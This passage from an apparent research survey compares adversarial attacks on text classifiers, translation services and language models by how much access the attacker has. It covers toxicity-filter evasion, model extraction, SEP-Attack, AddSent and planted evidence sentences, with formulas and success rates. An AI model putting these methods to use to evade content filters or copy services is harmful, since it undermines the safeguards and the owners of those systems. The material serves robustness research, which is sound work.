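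The attack is pure-model-agnostic because no output from Perspective influenced the altered comments. Gil and colleagues stopped altering each comment when their own classifier's classification changed, and they sent Perspective only one version. The 42% includes comments that moved only from "toxic" to "uncertain", which a cautious website might still hold for review. Annotators still called 87.6% of altered comments toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered toxic comments, although this check used a different version of DistFlip. Gil and colleagues chose training data meant to resemble the target's, so an attacker with less suitable data would probably do worse.

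### Stand-ins trained on the target's answers

Papernot and colleagues wanted to avoid collecting a large labelled dataset, so they had the target do the labelling. Their attack on classifiers of handwritten digits trains a stand-in in five steps:

1. Collect a small set of images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Choose a type of network suited to the task.
3. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
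4. Train the stand-in on those labels.
5. Make a new image from each existing one, then return to step 3.

The rule for making new images is

S′ = S ∪ {x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S}.

Here S is the current set of images, F is the stand-in, and Õ(x) is the label that the target gave to image *x*. The Jacobian J_F(x) measures how each of the stand-in's output scores would change if each pixel changed slightly. The attacker takes the row for the target's label and moves every pixel by a small step λ in the direction that raises the stand-in's score for that label. The new images vary in ways that affect the stand-in's output, so labelling them helps to show where the target switches from one label to another. The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. Each image needs one query to the target.

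The stand-in doesn't have to be good at the task. Papernot and colleagues started from 150 images from a standard test set and trained a stand-in that read 81.20% of digits correctly. Images altered to fool it also fooled a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind 84.24% of the time. When they started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the stand-in's accuracy was only 67.00%, but the attack still succeeded 78.72% of the time.

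Sometimes a stand-in works better than the target's own gradients. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist small changes, then attacked it with the gradient-sign method. The attack fooled the classifier 10.12% of the time when computed on the classifier itself and 38.54% of the time when computed on a stand-in. The training had made the target's gradients less useful without removing all its errors, much as rescaled confidence did for text classifiers, but it had not affected the stand-in's gradients. When they trained the target to resist larger changes, both attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time.

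The rule for making new images doesn't work on text, because text can't change by a small step in every position. Attackers instead query the target with ordinary sentences or even nonsense. Krishna, Tomar and Parikh (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied question-answering and other models using random sequences of words arranged to suit each task. With a few hundred dollars' worth of queries, they got copies that performed only slightly worse than the originals. Papernot and colleagues had tried random noise as training images and found that their stand-ins learned nothing from it. Krishna and colleagues assumed that both the target and the copy were built on a large pretrained model such as BERT. Their nonsense queries probably worked because the copy had already learned a good deal about language before the first query.

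### Imitating a translation service

*Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) describes attacks on the English-to-German services of Google, Bing and Systran, which returned translations without probabilities. Wallace and colleagues sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences and trained a transformer to reproduce its translations. They estimate that the data for such a model could cost as little as $10.

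They then attacked the imitation models using the models' gradients. At every position in a sentence, they shortlisted 50 replacement tokens with the same linear estimate that HotFlip uses, ran the imitation model on each, and kept the best. Replacing "100°F" with "102°F" in a cry for help made Google translate the temperature as "22°C", which is mild.

To measure success, they picked a word in each German translation and tried to make the model output its opposite. They tested 200 sentences per service.

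| Service | BLEU of the service | BLEU of its imitation | Attacks that worked on the imitation | Share of those that also worked on the service | Worked on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19.3% |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 79.5% | 12.0% | 9.5% |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 77.0% | 23.0% | 17.7% |

The last column is the product of the two before it and gives the attacker's chance of success on a given sentence. This is much lower than the success rate on the imitation. The Bing imitation translated nearly as well as Bing itself, but its attacks transferred only about half as often as those from the other imitations. Translation quality is therefore a poor predictor of how useful a stand-in will be.

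Wallace and colleagues used the imitation models to find phrases that disrupt the translation of almost any input. Adding the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times to the end of a sentence made Systran's output almost unrelated to its normal translation, with a BLEU overlap of 5.46. Adding seven random tokens gave an overlap of about 60. Another phrase made Bing omit that phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 test sentences.

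### How much the target's answers help

Wallace and colleagues also ran an unusually well-controlled comparison between an imitation and an independent stand-in. They trained the stand-in, a model of the same type, on the same English sentences, but with human translations from the public dataset instead of Google's. Its attacks fooled Google's system 8.8% of the time, and training on Google's translations roughly doubled that rate.

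In a laboratory version with smaller models, attacks computed on an imitation model fooled the model it imitated 38% of the time. Attacks transferred between two models trained on separate halves of the same data, neither of which had seen the other's output, succeeded 11.5% of the time. Wallace and colleagues call the second figure a very rough baseline, since models trained on half the data differ from an imitation in other ways too.

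Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. When they used a Claude model instead of the stand-in they had trained on 50 of the target's labels, the average success rate fell by about 23 percentage points. This comparison is less clean because their method targets clusters of labels that the small stand-in had learned, and a language model accessed through a service is very different from that stand-in.

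More detailed answers from the target also help the attacker. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) copied BERT classifiers that returned probabilities. It used the copy's gradients to find the most influential words in a text, then put typing errors in them. On AG News, the altered texts fooled the original classifier 47.5% of the time after about 112,000 training queries and 53.6% after five times as many. When the target returned only labels, the rate after about 112,000 queries fell to 33.0%.

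He and colleagues also varied the size of the models. Attacks on the smaller version of BERT transferred 47.5% of the time from a stand-in of the same size and 37.2% of the time from a larger one. Matching the target's design helped more than using a stronger model. An attacker who doesn't know the design can't be sure of matching it, but could in some cases afford to train several copies. Copying the smallest of the four targets took 7,098 queries, which He and colleagues priced at $7.10.

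### SEP-Attack: four stand-ins and ten attempts

The best recent results from independent text stand-ins come from *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author earlier introduced the label-only HQA-Attack. SEP-Attack uses several stand-ins at once, on the theory that a text that fools all of them is more likely to fool a model it wasn't tested on. To attack BERT, it uses four other classifiers: ALBERT, RoBERTa, and two older kinds of network.

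It first needs a single score for how firmly the stand-ins hold to the right answer. For a text X with correct label *y*,

δ(X) = Σₙ wₙ · (Mₙ(X, y) − max Mₙ(X, y′)),

where Mₙ(X, y) is the probability that stand-in *n* gives to the right label, the maximum runs over all the wrong labels *y*′, and wₙ is the stand-in's weight. The term in brackets is the right label's lead. It turns negative when that stand-in gets the text wrong, and the attacker looks for edits that make the total as low as possible.

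The weights affect which edits look best. Suppose there are two stand-ins, A and B, and the attacker can replace either "contrived" or "estranged".

| Text | Lead on A | Lead on B | δ with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | δ with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| "contrived" replaced | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "estranged" replaced | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

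Replacing "estranged" gives the lower score with equal weights, but replacing "contrived" does when A has more weight. The attacker can't find the right weights because they can't find out which stand-in the target resembles. Liu and colleagues therefore try four sets of weights that are as different as possible.

They do this with a determinantal point process, a way of picking varied items from a large pool. The attacker generates many random sets of weights and computes the matrix of dot products between them. The probability of picking a selection is proportional to the determinant of its part of the matrix, which is large when the selected sets point in different directions. The determinant is 0.36 for the pair (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), but only 0.01 for the near-duplicates (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3). With four stand-ins, the method can usefully pick at most four sets, because the determinant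 for any five is zero.

For each set of weights, SEP-Attack then edits the text. It deletes each word in turn to estimate its importance, as TextFooler does, but on the stand-ins. It then goes through the words in a random order that favours important ones, replacing each with the synonym that lowers δ most. The deletion scores are unreliable because every replacement changes the context for the remaining words, so SEP-Attack makes too many edits and then undoes some. The limit on the distance from the original is 0.15, but the attack continues until it reaches 0.20. It then tests how restoring each original word changes δ, restores the one that weakens the attack least, and repeats until the text is within the limit. If the distance is the share of words changed, SEP-Attack would make eight replacements in a 40-word news item and then undo two or three.

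SEP-Attack repeats this editing ten times for each of the four sets of weights, which gives 40 candidates. To rank them, it swaps some of the replaced words in each candidate for other synonyms and averages δ over the resulting texts. Candidates with a low average rank higher because they are less likely to depend on a quirk of the four stand-ins. The attacker sends the top ten to the target and counts a success if any of them works.

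### What SEP-Attack's results establish

Liu and colleagues attacked 500 texts from each of four datasets. The table gives success rates against BERT. The other transfer attacks also had ten attempts, and the attacks that query the target had 100 queries.

| Texts | SEP-Attack | Best rival transfer attack | TextFooler | Best query-based rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 70.2% | 38.0% | 47.1% | 63.1% |
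| AG News | 58.8% | 22.4% | 18.8% | 40.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.0% | 42.7% | 14.8% | 45.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | 99.1% | 37.4% | 7.1% | 45.4% |

On this evidence, an attacker who knows nothing about the target appears to beat attackers who query it a hundred times, but that limit is too low for some of the rival attacks. On most IMDB reviews, TextFooler uses up its hundred queries before it has finished ranking the words. In tests that Guo and colleagues reported alongside GBDA, where TextFooler had enough queries to finish, it cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 93.0% to 13.6%, a success rate of 85%, with an average of 1,134 queries. On AG News, it took 357 queries and succeeded 87% of the time, far above SEP-Attack's 58.8%.

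Lee and colleagues' Bayesian method, however, was designed to save queries. It produced the 40.5% on AG News and the 45.4% on IMDB, and SEP-Attack clearly beat it on all four datasets. The comparison does not include the newer label-only attack LBA, which did well against BERT with as few as 50 queries.

The comparison with other transfer attacks is fairer because they had the same ten attempts. SEP-Attack's lead over them is large, but the reasons for it are less clear. When Liu and colleagues replaced the carefully varied weights with random ones, success on AG News fell only from 58.8% to 57.3%. Removing the ranking by neighbours instead lowered it to 58.4%, a difference of about two texts. This small effect is unsurprising because the number of neighbours is 2% of the text's length, rounded up, so a 43-word news item has only one.

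On Yelp, the same test shows a larger benefit from the ranking, with success rising from 92.7% to 99.1%. But the full attack's success rate on Yelp is 93.0% in the main results and in two further tests with the same settings. The main result for IMDB is also 99.1%, so someone may have copied the wrong number. If 93.0% is right, the ranking added 0.3 points.

Overshooting the limit made more difference. Stopping at 0.175 instead of 0.20 cut the success rate on AG News from 58.8% to 50.2%. Continuing to 0.225 raised it only to 59.6% and took nearly 50% longer. Most of SEP-Attack's advantage probably comes from searching repeatedly and revising its choices, which it can do because trials on a stand-in don't require queries to the target model.

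The attack also makes heavy edits, because it gets no sign from the target that a text already works and so uses nearly all of the permitted distance every time. On an IMDB review, 15% of the words would be about 32 replacements, compared with about 13 for TextFooler. Some of SEP-Attack's replacements change what the review says. In one example, "good performances" became "adequate performances" and "challenged" became "disproved". Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to label the altered texts, so the near-perfect result on IMDB may include reviews that a reader would also find less positive.

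The results on commercial services are mixed. Liu and colleagues used 100 Yelp reviews and again allowed SEP-Attack ten attempts and the query-based attacks 100 queries. SEP-Attack fooled Google's sentiment service on 75.3% of reviews, about twice the best rival's 37.1%. On Alibaba's service, it succeeded on 64.1% (59 of 92 reviews), compared with 59.8% (55 of 92) for LeapAttack, a difference that chance could easily produce. Against three language models that are now old, SEP-Attack succeeded on 32.3% to 41.6% of AG News items and 64.4% to 72.9% of Yelp reviews.

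### Counting attempts

Allowing ten attempts per text can make a weak attack look strong. In the AG News test, the average version's success rate could be anywhere from 5.9%, if only one of the ten versions worked for each successful text, to 58.8%, if all ten always worked or failed together. Liu and colleagues' headline figures don't show where in this range it falls.

In Wang and colleagues' results, allowing five attempts instead of one raised the success rate on emotional messages from 45.5% to 69.4%, averaged over their two GPT models. If the attempts had been independent, five would have succeeded on about 95% of messages, so versions of the same text evidently tend to fail together.

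In GBDA's transfer experiment, Guo and colleagues optimised the table of probabilities on GPT-2, then drew texts from it and sent them to BERT until BERT made a mistake or they had drawn 1,000.

| Texts | BERT's accuracy before | After GBDA from GPT-2 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 8.8% | 107 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.3% | 2.6% | 43 |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.0% | 8.5% | 116 |

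The averages seem to include the texts on which the attack failed. It failed on about 9% of the AG News texts that BERT first got right, and if each of these used all 1,000 draws, they would account for roughly 93 of the average 107 queries. The attack would then have needed only about 16 draws for each text on which it succeeded. The table that Guo and colleagues made on GPT-2 also worked on other models without further optimisation. On AG News, it cut ALBERT's accuracy to 7.5% and RoBERTa's to 10.7%.

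These are strong results, but the altered texts were less similar to the originals than those from GBDA's direct attack on BERT. On AG News, the average similarity was 0.69, compared with 0.82 for the direct attack. Guo and colleagues found that putting less weight on similarity made the texts transfer better but led to more aggressive changes.

Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a transfer attack and correctly point out that it needs only labels from the target, BERT. Without those labels, however, the attacker would have many altered texts and no way to tell which ones work. The experiment doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed if they could send only one text and had to choose it without any labels.

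### A rule for classifying these attacks

Checking whether the target's outputs influenced the successful text is a more reliable way to classify an attack than using a label such as "transfer-based", which describes only how the attacker searched for the edits. The attacker may have used those outputs to train the stand-in, choose words, decide when to stop, or select from a set of finished texts. If so, the attack is half-model-agnostic, and its query count is the number of outputs used. If the attacker used no outputs in any of these ways and never had the target's parameters, the attack is pure-model-agnostic.

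The rule helps classify attacks that use both a stand-in and queries to the target. *Explain2Attack* (2020) trains a stand-in on similar text and uses it to rank the words, which avoids the queries TextFooler makes when it ranks words by deleting them. The attacker still queries the target while crafting the altered text, so the attack is half-model-agnostic. A follow-up, *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information* (2021), trains the same sort of stand-in on the target's probabilities. This attack is also half-model-agnostic, but its query count should include the queries used for training.

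| Attack | How the target's outputs influenced the successful text | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gil and colleagues on Perspective | They didn't | Pure-model-agnostic |
| Wallace and colleagues, model trained on human translations | They didn't | Pure-model-agnostic |
| Wallace and colleagues, imitation models | About 4.5 million translations trained each stand-in | Half-model-agnostic |
| He and colleagues | Thousands of probabilities or labels trained the stand-in | Half-model-agnostic |
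| Wang and colleagues | 50 labels trained the stand-in, and up to five more picked the winner | Half-model-agnostic |
| Liu and colleagues, SEP-Attack | Up to ten labels picked the winner | Half-model-agnostic |
| Guo and colleagues, GBDA from GPT-2 | Up to 1,000 labels decided when to stop | Half-model-agnostic |

SEP-Attack is the most borderline case. It chooses its stand-in models and generates its ten candidates without using the target. It would be pure-model-agnostic if it had only one candidate, but having ten makes it half-model-agnostic, for the same reason as Jia and Liang's AddSent. Liu and colleagues list the ten attempts as a query budget.

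Some attackers, such as spammers, can post ten versions of an advertisement and profit if any of them gets past the filter, without checking which one did. The filter's decisions don't influence the attack, so it remains pure-model-agnostic. But its success rate is for a batch of ten posts, so it isn't comparable with the success rate of a single text.

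## How access changes the damage to the same target

Charmer, which uses only the target's scores, beat two attacks that use gradients, but it also made a different kind of edit. Comparisons like that can't isolate the effect of access. A fair test would attack one target with several levels of access and keep everything else the same. Jia and Liang came close to this with question answering in 2017, as did Ebrahimi and colleagues with translation in 2018.

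### Building a distracting sentence

Jia and Liang used SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a run of words in the paragraph. The score is F1, which here measures how far the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the right one. If the right answer is "John Elway" and the model answers "Elway", it scores 67 out of 100.

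All four attacks add text to the end of the paragraph and leave the question unchanged. AddOneSent and AddSent use the same procedure to write a distractor. One example question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question so that the new sentence can't answer it. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
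2. The program picks a fake answer of the right type. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and chose one fake answer for each by hand. Here it is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers separately correct the grammar, and three more throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer.

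This leaves up to five approved sentences, all written without using the target. AddOneSent adds one at random, while AddSent tries each on the target and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

AddAny adds ten words that need not be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions one at a time. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word in the question, then keeps whichever lowers the target's expected F1 the most. Suppose the target gives a probability of 0.9 to the right answer, "Prague", and 0.1 to an answer that shares no words with it. The expected F1 is 0.9. A new word might lower that to 0.7 without changing the target's answer, so AddAny needs score access to detect the progress.

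AddAny makes up to six passes over the ten word positions in its string. After the third pass, it adds four new starting strings and works on all five together. For a ten-word question, this takes up to 5,400 queries. AddCommon runs the same search without the question's words as candidates, so its maximum is 3,600.

### What feedback added

The table gives F1 scores for two kinds of model, each as a single model and as an ensemble, which combines several models' predictions.

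| Attack | What the attacker reads | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 75.6 |
| AddOneSent | Nothing | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 43.4 |
| AddSent | Up to five answers | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Up to thousands of sets of probabilities | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 | 46.1 |
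| AddAny | Up to thousands of sets of probabilities | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

(Jia and Liang give the first average as 75.7, but the four scores average 75.6.)

AddOneSent and AddSent give the cleanest comparison because they draw on the same sentences and put them in the same place. AddOneSent, which uses none of the model's answers, lowered the average score by 32 points. AddSent, which uses up to five, lowered it by another 12, so nearly three quarters of its damage required no feedback from the model. The proportion is about the same across all sixteen models that Jia and Liang tested, where the average fell from 75.4 to 46.6 under AddOneSent and to 36.4 under AddSent. Scores under the two attacks differed by 7 to 13 points on every model.

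AddSent uses its feedback only to choose among finished sentences, so the 12 points are really the value of extra attempts.

AddAny did far more damage than AddSent, but access doesn't explain all of the difference. AddAny had thousands of queries and the target's probabilities, and it was also free to write gibberish, which it fits so closely to one target that the same string does much less harm to others. AddCommon had the same kind of access and the same freedom but couldn't use the question's own words, and it left the average score at 46.1, which is 39 points higher than AddAny did. The question's words account for that gap, which is more than three times what feedback added to AddOneSent. Jia and Liang didn't try random strings of question words, so it is unclear how much damage those words would do without the search.

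On average, AddCommon did slightly less damage with thousands of queries than AddOneSent did with none. Knowing that the models err by matching words in the question to words in the paragraph was about as useful as querying them thousands of times. But the results varied by model. AddOneSent did more damage to the two ensembles, AddCommon did more to the single BiDAF model, and the attacks tied on the single Match-LSTM model.

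Knowledge of the task can also help an attacker choose which questions to attack. Of the questions on which the BiDAF ensemble withstood AddSent, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those on which it failed. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the successes and 11.8% of the failures, because changing one word of a short question can make the distractor irrelevant. An attacker could find long questions with little exact overlap just by reading the questions and paragraphs.

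### What happened when people took the test

Crowd workers scored 92.6 on the original questions, 89.2 under AddOneSent and 79.5 under AddSent. Most of the 13-point drop under AddSent comes from the scoring rather than from the added sentences fooling people. Jia and Liang showed each version of a paragraph to a different group of three people and counted the worst result, as AddSent does with a model. If each group got 5% of questions wrong by accident, at least one of five groups would get 23% of them wrong.

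The wrong answers support this explanation. When people's answers went from right to wrong, only 27.3% of the new answers came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the models. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the sentences that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble and found only one that a reader could take as answering the question.

### Random and gradient-chosen edits in translation

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked systems that read French, German or Czech one character at a time and translate it into English. One attacker used the HotFlip method to choose an edit for every word from the gradient, while the other chose edits at random. Neither could turn a word into another word that the system knew.

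On unaltered text, the systems had BLEU scores of 37.5 for French, 31.8 for German and 26.4 for Czech, with a slightly more thorough search for the best translation than in the attack tests. These are the scores after one edit to every word:

| Edit | French: gradient | French: random | German: gradient | German: random | Czech: gradient | Czech: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a character | 4.27 | 6.98 | 4.50 | 6.87 | 4.31 | 6.09 |
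| Insert a character | 4.74 | 4.85 | 3.91 | 4.31 | 4.66 | 5.86 |
| Delete a character | 4.99 | 5.86 | 5.63 | 5.73 | 6.30 | 6.62 |
| Swap two neighbours | 4.87 | 5.20 | 4.94 | 4.74 | 6.05 | 5.82 |

Random insertions were almost as harmful as gradient-chosen ones in French, and random swaps were slightly more harmful than gradient-chosen ones in German and Czech. The gradient helped most with replacements, where the attacker has to choose a new character as well as a position.

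Full access added so little damage here mainly because one random insertion per word had already removed 87% of the French score. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that general damage to such a brittle system is a poor way to compare attackers. Limiting attackers to one or two edits per sentence would have been more informative.

The gap between random and gradient-chosen edits can be wider when the target is more robust. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a second French system on text with random edits. It scored 32.6 under random edits and 13.6 under gradient-chosen ones, a gap of 19 points. The ordinary system scored 6.9 and 5.4, a gap of 1.5 points. The larger gap is somewhat inflated because the gradient attack on the second system started from text that already contained random edits, so a word could carry two changes instead of one.

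### Removing or planting a chosen word

The attacker may want something more specific than a bad translation, such as a translation with one word removed or replaced. Gradients suit this well because the attacker only has to change the loss. The attacker can remove a word by looking for edits that raise the loss on it, ignoring the rest of the sentence, or replace it by looking for edits that lower the loss on the new word.

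An attack that wrecks the whole sentence shouldn't count, so Ebrahimi and colleagues required

BLEU(T, T_adv) / BLEU(T, T_p) ≥ α,

where T is the original translation, T_adv is the translation after the attack, and T_p is a perfect result, with the chosen word gone or replaced and every other word intact. A high α demands that the rest of the translation survive. In one German sentence, changing "Feministin" to "FbeminisMin" turned "feminist" into "ruin" and left the other words alone, for a ratio of 1.00.

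The gradient attacker was far more successful than the random one at both removing and planting words. Ebrahimi and colleagues show the success rates only as curves, but they list the effort that removing a word took:

| Source language | Characters changed: gradient | Characters changed: random | Queries: gradient | Queries: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
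| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

The query counts appear to be totals for test sets of about 1,100 sentences. That would be roughly two queries per French sentence with the gradient and eight without it. The running times were similar because computing and sorting gradients also takes time.

Planting a word was harder even with the gradient. The main test targeted the word the system ranked second most likely. When the attacker targeted the hundredth most likely word, the success rate was less than a tenth as high.

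Access to the model probably helps more with precise goals because so few edits achieve them. Almost any misspelling can spoil a translation, but hardly any will turn "therapist" into "psychopath". The random attacker was also weak, because it apparently used the translations only to check whether the word had gone. A competent half-model-agnostic attacker would test many edits and build on the best. The gradient attacker also kept five candidate texts at a time when trying to plant words. The experiment therefore measures how much better a well-guided search does than guessing, and its advantage over a good query-based attack would be smaller.

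### The same comparison on current language models

The nearest modern counterpart to AddSent and AddOneSent is the attack in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* by Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied typing errors. The attack adds one sentence to the evidence that a model has to judge. The sentence is supposed to be true according to that evidence, but it casts doubt on a step between the evidence and the right answer. In one task, the model answers medical questions about research abstracts, and in the other, it decides whether a piece of code has a security flaw.

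A language model, GPT-5.6-luna, writes up to ten candidate sentences. In one version of the attack, the attacker tries them on the target until one produces a wrong answer. In the other, GPT-5.6-luna picks the most promising sentence without consulting the target. These are the success rates for four of the ten targets and the average for all ten:

| Target | Medical: no queries | Medical: up to ten queries | Code: no queries | Code: up to ten queries |
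|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 36.6% | 59.6% | 32.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 26.8% | 47.6% | 20.5% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 40.3% | 76.7% | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28.3% | 48.7% | 83.1% | 97.2% |
| Average of ten | 37.4% | 65.9% | 56.1% | 84.3% |

Feedback helped against every target on both tasks. Without queries, the attack still achieved 57% of the average success rate it had with feedback on medical questions, and 67% on code. As with AddSent, feedback here means more attempts, and the attacker had ten instead of five.

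Half the code samples had a flaw, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Before the attack, DeepSeek-R1-32B was right on 55.3% of the samples and Qwen2.5-32B on 58.0%, so many of their answers that the attack overturned must have been lucky guesses. The figures for the two GPT-5.6 models deserve more weight, because those models were right about 70% of the time. But the first row of the table isn't a true test of an attacker without access, because GPT-5.6-luna chose sentences to fool itself.

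Careful selection seems to partly make up for the lack of queries. Across eight proprietary models, the attacker's first sentence overturned 18.6% of correct answers to medical questions, and the best of ten overturned 57.8%. Of the sentences the attacker chose without queries, 26.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6-terra, one of the eight models. The comparison is rough because this last figure comes from only one model.

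Feedback may also favour sentences that break the rules. Language models acting as judges found unsupported facts in 11.9% of the medical sentences that the attacker had tested on the target, compared with 8.4% of untested ones. For code, the figures were 4.2% and 2.6%. An attacker who keeps the sentences that work will keep some that work because they are false. Even a true caveat can be a problem on the medical task, where "maybe" is a possible answer, because it might lead a careful reader to change "yes" to "maybe".

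*RL-ATTACK* (2026) also reports that an attacker trained on the target's answers consistently lowered language models' accuracy more than an untrained attacker did.

### Asking the target how sure it is

When a chat service returns no probabilities, an attacker can still estimate them by asking the model to state its confidence. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, asked models for several guesses at a text's label and a confidence level for each, from "Highest" to "Lowest". They combined the replies into an estimated probability and kept any synonym substitution that lowered it.

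Against Llama-3-8B, this attack succeeded on 19.7% of film-review sentences and 45.7% of yes/no questions that take several steps to answer. The best label-only rival, SSPAttack, succeeded on 9.7% and 29.7%. However, the two attacks search differently. SSPAttack starts from a heavily altered text, as HQA-Attack does, while the new attack changes the original text one word at a time.

Formento and colleagues also ran their own search with a cruder signal, a single guess and a single confidence score. Success on the yes/no questions fell from 45.7% to 25.9%, which suggests that detailed feedback helps the attack considerably. But this way of asking also changed the target's behaviour, raising Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the unaltered questions from 60.1% to 65.0%.

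Other settings can affect an attack's success more than access does. In a test on GPT-4o, SSPAttack fooled the model on 5 of 94 film-review sentences, and the confidence-based attack fooled it on 14 of 96. Allowing more synonyms and more changed words, and ranking the words first, raised the confidence-based attack's success rate from 14.6% to 28.4%, a bigger gain than the one from switching attacks.

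### When having no access is crippling

The largest gap on a single target is in document search. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested attacks that plant documents to fool retrievers, models that find documents relevant to a question. With full access to the retriever Contriever, the attacks succeeded 89% to 99% of the time, but documents written to fool other retrievers almost never worked on it.

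Neither AddOneSent nor this transfer attack used the target. AddOneSent exploited a tendency that all sixteen question-answering models shared, while the planted documents exploited details of particular retrievers that Contriever evidently didn't share. According to the study, however, an attacker who first built a faithful stand-in for the target might do much better.

### What else changes along with access

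Holding the target fixed isn't enough if the attacks use their information badly. The word-order tests by Yoo and colleagues give an example. These are success rates against BERT with synonyms from a database called HowNet:

| Texts | Order from gradients | Order from deleting each word | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 77.6% | 91.9% | 72.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 56.6% | 53.6% | 48.8% |
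| Sentence pairs (does one follow from the other?) | 68.4% | 84.8% | 82.6% |

On two of the three sets of texts, the attacker with gradients did much worse than the one who deleted words, despite having the most access. On the sentence pairs, the gradient attacker also did worse than one who chose the order at random. An attacker with the weights could have deleted words too, so the gradient attacker did worse because it used gradients poorly, not because it had more access.

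The number of trials can be just as misleading. Howe and colleagues compared GCG, a gradient attack, with a similar attack that adds ten random tokens. On film reviews and spam, GCG ran for 10 rounds and the random attack for 1,280, but GCG tests 128 candidates in each round, so both could try 1,280 texts. On three other tasks, GCG ran for only two rounds, so the random attack could try five times as many texts.

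GCG also keeps its best text and improves it, while the random attack draws ten new tokens on every trial. An attacker could keep the best text without using gradients, so any gap between the two attacks combines the benefit of the gradient with the benefit of building on earlier trials.

The query budget can change which ordering method works better. Yoo and colleagues found that random order beat deletion order with very few queries, but deletion order did better with a larger budget.

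Differences in filters can also go unnoticed when attacks are compared. Yoo and colleagues point out that Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with Alzantot's genetic attack even though the two attacks used different automatic checks on the altered text.

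## Whether attacks made without the target generalise across models and tasks

Niu and Bansal's definition guarantees only that an attacker can run a pure-model-agnostic attack on any model that accepts the same kind of text. Only experiments can show whether such attacks also harm many models and whether they work on many tasks.

A text fitted to one model can still be pure-model-agnostic with respect to another, so a fair experiment should also compare texts made without consulting any model against texts fitted to a model other than the target.

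### The same distractors on four models

Jia and Liang made this comparison in question answering. Their AddOneSent attack adds a random distracting sentence, AddSent adds whichever of up to five sentences lowers a given model's score most, and AddAny can use thousands of queries to build a ten-word string against that model. They tested the texts fitted to each of four models on the other three. The table shows F1 scores, with an asterisk where the attacker had fitted the text to the model being tested.

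| Attack | Fitted to | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| AddOneSent | No model | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| AddSent | Match-LSTM, single | 27.3* | 33.4 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| AddSent | Match-LSTM, ensemble | 31.6 | 29.4* | 40.2 | 38.7 |
| AddSent | BiDAF, single | 32.7 | 34.8 | 34.3* | 37.4 |
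| AddSent | BiDAF, ensemble | 32.7 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 34.2* |
| AddAny | Match-LSTM, single | 7.6* | 54.1 | 57.1 | 60.9 |
| AddAny | Match-LSTM, ensemble | 44.9 | 11.7* | 50.4 | 54.8 |
| AddAny | BiDAF, single | 58.4 | 60.5 | 4.8* | 46.4 |
| AddAny | BiDAF, ensemble | 48.8 | 51.1 | 25.0 | 2.7* |

AddAny reduced the average score to 6.7 on the model the attacker had queried and to 51.0 on the other three, so only about a third of the damage carried over. AddSent reduced it to 31.3 on the queried model and 36.1 on the others, so nearly nine tenths carried over. AddOneSent reduced it to 43.4.

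The heavily fitted strings did the least harm to a model the attacker had never queried, as Niu and Bansal's claim would predict. But the lightly fitted sentences did more harm than the unfitted ones in all twelve pairings of one model with another. Jia and Liang conclude that examples that fool one model are more likely to fool others. Presumably some of the five candidate sentences are better distractors than the rest, and trying them on any similar model helps to find the good ones.

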